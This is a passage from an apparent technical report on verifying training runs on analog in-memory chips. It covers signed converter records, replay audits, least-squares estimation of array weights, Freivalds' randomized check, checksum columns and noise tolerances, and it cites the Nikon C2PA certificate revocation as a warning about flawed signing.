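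| Claim | Neither | Trusted recorder only | Checked core only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | The declared data fit the record | The machine sent inputs computed from the declared data and earlier readings to the core | The declared data and claimed weights explain the gradients, within a tolerance | They explain the gradients, and the training ran on this machine |
| Loss | Correct for the recorded outputs | Correct for the real outputs, whatever weights the core held | Correct for the claimed weights, within a tolerance | Correct for the claimed weights and the real outputs |
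| Hyperparameters | The trainer applied them correctly to the recorded gradients | The machine also fired the resulting pulses | The trainer applied them to plausible gradients | The machine applied them to plausible gradients |
| Number of steps | The record contains this many consistent steps | The machine performed exactly this many | The recorded steps describe plausible training | The machine performed exactly this many steps of plausible training |

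Without either safeguard, the claim about hyperparameters is the most secure, because it concerns digital arithmetic. But it covers only the recorded run, which the trainer may have invented or left incomplete.

If the recorder is trusted, the trainer cannot invent codes or run unrecorded training on the same chip. The core may still hold weights other than the claimed ones, either because the trainer loaded them before recording began or because the devices did not respond properly to the pulses. The current might also come from a source other than the array. Haeberlen and colleagues found that an auditor who can trust the recording software can detect more kinds of cheating. They suggest remote attestation, in which hardware proves which software it is running. For a converter record, attestation would also have to cover the wiring between the array and the recorder.

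If the auditor checks the codes but cannot trust the recorder, a trainer could calculate suitable codes on a digital computer, add artificial noise, and use the analog chip for something else. This would require a full digital training run, so the record would describe real training, but on different hardware. That might satisfy a customer who only wants the model, but not a government that needs to know what the chip did. Testing the chip instead of the codes would not solve this, because a working chip does not prove that the codes came from it.

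Even with both safeguards, a replay repeats any mistake in the agreed software. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that their audits also pass when a run triggers a bug in the reference software. Replay also can't detect training on chips outside the agreement.

### Signing codes at the converter

If the trainer owns the hardware, a trusted recorder is hard to arrange. A partial solution is to build a signing circuit next to the converters, with a secret key that the trainer cannot read. One signature can cover the hash of all the codes in a product or a step, so the circuit would not have to sign each code. The signed message should also include a counter, the calibration settings and a hash of the inputs. Otherwise, the trainer could pass off a genuine reading from one step as coming from another.

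If the key stays secret and the circuit accepts data only from the converters, the signature proves that these converters produced the codes, but not what caused the currents. If the array held the wrong weights, the codes would still have valid signatures, just as a camera that signs its photographs would sign a photograph of a printed forgery.

The signing process itself can also fail. In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign images under C2PA, an industry standard for documenting where an image comes from. The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera could sign image data it had not captured, and Nikon confirmed the flaw within about a week of the release. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon paused the service and revoked every certificate issued up to then, according to Digital Camera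 World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

The revocation also affected honest photographers, whose images lost their proof of origin, and it did not immediately stop people from relying on the old signatures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default and still accepted the images. The tools rejected the images when Horshack forced a revocation check.

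A similar flaw in signed converters could do more harm. If the manufacturer had to revoke the certificates after months of training, an honest trainer would lose the evidence for all those steps and could not regenerate the codes. The trainer would be safer if the auditor also had evidence that did not depend on the signatures. The auditor's software would also have to check for revocations every time.

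### What the scheme still achieves

After a successful replay, the only open question is whether each set of codes is a noisy version of the matrix product Wx or Wᵀδ. These products make up most of the arithmetic in a training step, but they are all linear, and the replay provides the inputs and outputs of each one, so the auditor can test them statistically.

Committing to the record during the run also forces the trainer to settle on an account before knowing how the model will turn out. If a witness or a leaked dataset later contradicts that account, the trainer cannot change the record to fit. A trainer who wants to forge codes must have them ready by the time of the commitment. Finding them takes computing, and the trainer must still do all the digital work, including the weight gradient. Forging saves only the analog products, which the hardware computes with little effort, so a trainer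 might do it to hide something but is unlikely to do it to save work.

Replay can also protect an honest trainer. Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that an audit never reports a fault in a correct machine, and that no valid evidence against such a machine can exist. A complete converter record can extend this protection to the digital side of analog training if the digital steps are deterministic. If such a run passes the replay but produces a poor model, engineers can rule out errors in carrying out the digital steps and examine the data, the agreed software and the analog hardware. The record can also help with this, for example by showing that one converter returned the same code for thousands of readings, or that one column's results began to shift at a particular step.

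## Can the record be used to test the analog core?

A replay supplies the inputs and outputs of every analog product, so an auditor who also knows the weights can compute each product digitally and compare it with the recorded code. The test works only within a tolerance, because every code includes noise. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the exact weights in the array, so the auditor has to estimate them first.

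Calculations without a named source are illustrative. They use the small language model of Wu and colleagues and the values assumed earlier for its 768-input layers. Those values are a typical output spread of 13 converter steps and noise of 1.3 steps, or 10% of the spread.

### Comparing one product at a time

When an auditor repeats a whole segment of training, as Shavit proposed, small differences build up from step to step, and the tolerance has to cover all of them. With the record, the auditor can check each product separately, so the tolerance only has to cover the error of a single operation, however long the run is. In the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, the auditor would predict codes 3 and 5 and find 3 and 6 in the record. A difference of one code is normal noise. The auditor then continues with code 6, as the machine did, so the prediction for the next layer starts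 from the inputs the machine actually used.

The auditor still has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the noise is Gaussian, about 56,000 of the 98 billion honest codes in one step of the small model will differ from the prediction by more than five standard deviations. To avoid nearly all false alarms, the auditor could set the limit at 7.5 standard deviations, or about 10 converter steps. The auditor could also use a stricter limit and check whether the number of codes beyond it is close to the number expected from noise.

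The auditor has to perform digitally the multiplications that the analog core was meant to save. This is practical for a few sampled steps. The forward and backward products of one step of the small model take about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.6 seconds of work for the graphics processor assumed earlier. In a run of 10²⁵ operations with 100,000 steps, checking 300 steps would take 0.2% of the computing of an equivalent digital run, or about $28,000 of rented processors. An auditor who decodes a record of low-order bits has to make the same predictions anyway.

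### Which weights should the auditor use?

The replay gives the auditor only the commanded weights. The real weights drift away from these, so a comparison with the commanded weights needs a wider tolerance as the run goes on. The typical difference between code and prediction would rise from 1.3 steps to about 1.5 with the 6% weight error from the earlier examples, and to about 4 with the 30% error.

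The auditor can avoid this by estimating the weights from the array's own behaviour. Le Gallo and colleagues did so to measure the accuracy of the HERMES chip. They programmed a random matrix W into each 256 × 256 core and sent 2,048 random input vectors x through it. From the measured outputs y, they calculated the matrix Ŵ that best explains them, in the sense that it minimises the distance between y and Ŵx. This is the method of *least squares*. They then divided the error as follows:

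- total error: y − Wx
- linear error: Ŵx − Wx
- residual error: y − Ŵx

The linear error comes mainly from weights that differ from their targets. The residual contains everything that no change of weights can explain, such as fresh read noise, voltage drops along the wires and converter outputs that are not exactly proportional to the current.

When the chip stored each weight in one device, nearly all of the error was linear and the residual was negligible by comparison. Using up to two devices per weight reduced the linear error enough that the residual became noticeable. Overall, the chip was about as precise as a digital circuit with 3-bit weights when it used one device per weight, and between 3 and 4 bits when it used up to two. By a rough calculation for evenly distributed weights, rounding to 3 bits causes an error of about 12% of a typical output, and rounding to 4 bits about 6%.

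An auditor can use both parts of the error. The residual shows whether the codes behave like products of the stated inputs with some fixed matrix, and the linear error shows how far that matrix is from the one the trainer claims. As the phase-change devices drifted, each at its own rate, the linear error grew even though the chip rescaled each core's results to compensate. The residual fell slightly. A tolerance for the residual may therefore stay valid for longer than a set of estimated weights.

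Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores*, used the same estimate on two cores of this size. To program the arrays better, they ran products with random inputs and adjusted all cells to reduce the output error, instead of reading and correcting each cell. With two devices per weight and 500 rounds of adjustment, the weight error almost disappeared, leaving only the residual.

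Their results also suggest that an auditor should prefer estimates from whole products to readings of single cells. The usual cell-by-cell method brought individual readings closer to their targets but gave less accurate products. The built-in converters measure a single cell's small current poorly, especially at low conductance. In a product, the currents of many cells add up to a signal that the converters can resolve.

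### Using training tokens as test inputs

Training already supplies large numbers of input vectors, and the weights stay fixed while the machine processes a batch. Suppose a layer has n inputs and the batch has B tokens. Each output then gives B equations for the same n unknown weights. If X holds the inputs of all tokens as columns and Y the outputs, the least-squares estimate is

Ŵ = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹.

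If the inputs vary independently and equally, and the batch has many more tokens than the layer has inputs, the error of one estimated weight, relative to a typical weight, is about

(noise / spread of the outputs) · √(n/B).

For the small model, this error is 0.1 × √(768/491,520), or 0.4%. For a typical starting weight of 167 pulses, one training step would determine the weight to within about 0.7 pulses. With 256 inputs, 2,048 test vectors and the same relative noise, the error would be about 3.5%, still well below the error of 3-bit weights.

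The number of tokens must be considerably larger than the number of inputs. With no more tokens than inputs, some matrix will normally fit any codes perfectly, even invented ones, so the residual is uninformative. For example, *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) simulates fine-tuning a language model with one billion parameters. Each step uses eight texts of 256 tokens, or 2,048 tokens in total, and the model's analog layers also have 2,048 inputs.

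The auditor could still check the weights that this fine-tuning changes. LoRA, the fine-tuning method, freezes each original matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the original. The first thin matrix turns the 2,048 inputs into 8 numbers, and the second turns these into the layer's outputs. Each output of the second matrix depends on only 8 weights, so 2,048 tokens are more than enough. For the first matrix, the auditor can use the backward pass, where each result also depends on only 8 weights.

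The simulation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs, and the smallest programmed weight change is also 0.02. If no weight exceeds 1 and the 8 scaled inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, this noise alone would cause an error of at most about 0.004 per estimated weight, a fifth of the smallest change. The frozen matrices change only through drift, so the auditor could combine many steps to estimate them.

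Real layer inputs are correlated, so some combinations of inputs hardly change within a batch, and the estimate is poor for the corresponding combinations of weights. If an input combination has a hundredth of the average variance, the error in the corresponding estimate is ten times as large. This matters little for testing codes, because such a combination also has little influence on the outputs. To check the weights themselves, the auditor could require extra products with random inputs. Le Gallo and colleagues measured 520 nanoseconds per product in the precise mode, so 2,048 products would take about a millisecond.

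### Comparing the change with the pulse counts

The auditor can estimate the weights at two successive training steps and compare the difference with the pulses applied in between. In the small model, this difference would have an error of about 0.9 pulses per weight. At the highest learning rate, the optimizer moves a weight by at most about five pulses per step, so the change in many individual weights would be hard to detect.

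Testing all the weights together gives a much clearer result. The auditor can plot the estimated change of each weight against its recorded pulse count and fit a straight line. The slope is 1 if the machine fired the pulses and they had their nominal effect, and 0 if it never fired them. For a 768 × 768 matrix, which has about 590,000 weights, the slope is accurate to about 0.1% if the pulse counts are typically around one and the errors are independent.

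In real devices the slope would differ from 1 because pulses are uneven. The auditor could fit upward and downward pulses separately. A 10% imbalance, as in the earlier example, would then appear as two different slopes, which the auditor could use to improve the commanded weights.

Unlike replay, this comparison can reveal whether a trainer trained the array off the record, because the estimates on either side of the gap would then differ by more than the recorded pulses explain. The auditor can also compare steps that are far apart, where the weight changes are larger but the measurement error is the same, though the random variation of the pulses also accumulates. The test assumes that the codes came from the array. If a trainer computed them digitally, it tests only whether they follow from weights that changed according to the recorded pulses.

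### Freivalds' check for a batch of products

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. For an analog layer with m outputs and n inputs, the check could work like this:

1. The auditor draws a random vector r with one entry, +1 or −1, for each of the m outputs.
2. The auditor computes u = Wᵀr once for the whole batch.
3. For each token, the auditor compares u · x with r · y.

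If y = Wx, the two numbers are equal. With the matrix from the earlier example,

W = [[0.5, −0.25], [0.25, 0.75]],

and r = (1, −1), the auditor gets u = (0.25, −1). For the input (1, 0.5), u · x is −0.25. The noise-free outputs 0.375 and 0.625 also give −0.25. The recorded outputs 0.375 and 0.75 give −0.375, which differs by one converter step.

A full product in a 768 × 768 layer takes 589,824 multiplications per token. The check takes 1,536 per token, 384 times fewer, plus 589,824 once to compute u. The auditor must still recompute the weight gradient to replay the step, but checking the forward and backward products would add very little to that work.

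The saving disappears if there is only one input vector, because computing Wᵀr then takes as many multiplications as computing Wx (*Maverick*, a paper about outsourcing the use of language models; Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026). An analog machine that updates its weights after every example, as the phase-change network of Nandakumar and colleagues did, would therefore gain nothing from the check.

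Merbaum and colleagues get around this limit with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error in the output over many values. They multiply the code's matrix by the weight matrix in advance, so each check needs only a few rows of the product. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for the multiplication. The method suits a fixed, public matrix and exact arithmetic. But the weights in a training array change at every step, and the encoding would spread the noise along with the errors.

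Freivalds' check needs a weight matrix, and estimating one takes at least as much arithmetic as computing the products. The auditor could save work by estimating the matrix from fewer tokens. Using a tenth of the small model's batch would give an error of about 1.3% of a typical weight, or two pulses.

### What noise does to the check

In exact arithmetic, Freivalds' check is very reliable. A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most one half, and k independent rounds reduce this to 2⁻ᵏ. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, replace the simple random entries with Gaussian ones. A wrong product then passes with probability zero, as long as the arithmetic is exact. If the checker accepts differences up to ε, the probability is at most

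2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the size of the errors in the product. Large errors are therefore easier to catch than small ones.

Analog noise requires a large ε. If each of n outputs has independent noise of size σ, the random sum has noise of σ√n, because the variances add. For 768 outputs and σ = 1.3 steps, that is 36 steps. A single code that is wrong by 20 steps is easy to detect in an entry-by-entry comparison, where the error is 15 times the noise, but in the random sum it is only about half the noise. Repeating the check on the same codes with new random signs improves detection only slowly, because each repetition includes the same noise.

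Errors in all the outputs add up in the same way as the noise, so the check still finds them. If someone replaces all 768 codes of a product with random ones that have the usual spread of 13 steps, the codes typically differ from the prediction by 18 steps, which is 14 times the noise. If the auditor accepts sums of up to five standard deviations of the noise, Ji and colleagues' formula gives such a product a 28% chance of passing. The chance that ten such products all pass is less than three in a million.

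An auditor could therefore apply the random check to every token in a sampled step and compare the codes individually for a smaller random selection of tokens. The auditor must draw the random numbers after the trainer has committed to the codes.

### Checksum columns in the array

A similar check can use an extra column in the array, where each weight is the sum of the other weights in its row. The column's output should equal the sum of the other outputs. The auditor can compare the two without digital multiplication or knowledge of the weights.

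Parrini, Soliman and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations*, simulated such checksums for image networks that had already been trained. They used sums within each array and sums across neighbouring arrays, so that the two mismatches together show where an error occurred. In ResNet-20, faults reduced accuracy to 12% of normal with one type of memory and 64% with another. With checksums for all four bits of each weight, the circuits detected 99.9% and 96.7% of the errors, respectively, and accuracy returned to 99% and 96% of normal. The checksums required 112 to 225% more memory cells, depending on how many arrays shared them, compared with 200% more for keeping three copies of everything and taking a majority vote.

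In a training array, the checksum column would also need updates, and each of its cells would need as many pulses as all the other cells in its row combined. The column's devices would respond imperfectly to these pulses, and the sum of 256 noisy outputs would have 16 times the noise of one, so the checksum would reveal only fairly large faults.

Fixed checksums also miss some errors completely. Ji and colleagues give the example of a correct product [[5, 6], [7, 6]]. If a memory fault swaps the columns, the result is [[6, 5], [6, 7]]. The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and both columns still add up to 12. A check with random factors would almost certainly detect the swap.

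Checksum columns help detect faults but don't protect against forgery, because anyone who can write false codes into the record can also add them up and write the matching checksum. The random check is better suited to an audit because the auditor computes one side of the comparison from the weights.

### Setting the tolerance

All of these tests depend on how much error the auditor accepts. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) set this limit by measurement on digital graphics processors, where rounding causes errors as noise does in an analog core. They repeatedly computed correct matrix products, applied Freivalds' check to them, and set the tolerance at three times the largest difference they found, relative to the size of the result.

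For 16-bit numbers, the largest difference was about 0.0002, so the tolerance was 0.0006. A product computed with 8-bit numbers differed by 0.0016 and failed. A 16-bit product passed at first but failed with a difference of 0.002 after Alpay and Başaran flipped one of its bits. On two other processors with the same architecture, the largest differences were at most 1.26 times as large, and heating a processor from 45 to 80 °C did not change the differences.

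An analog core would need a much looser limit. Noise of 10% of a typical output is about 500 times the difference that Alpay and Başaran measured for 16-bit numbers. The noise also varies with the conductances, the reading mode and the temperature, so the auditor would have to calibrate each chip separately and repeat the calibration during a long run. The auditor should choose the calibration inputs and supervise the measurements, because a chip that is unusually noisy during calibration would get too loose a limit.

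This kind of test cannot rule out changes smaller than its noise tolerance. Alpay and Başaran put this tolerance at 0.1% of the output for 16-bit numbers and 0.5% for 8-bit numbers on one processor. It would be considerably larger on an analog core.
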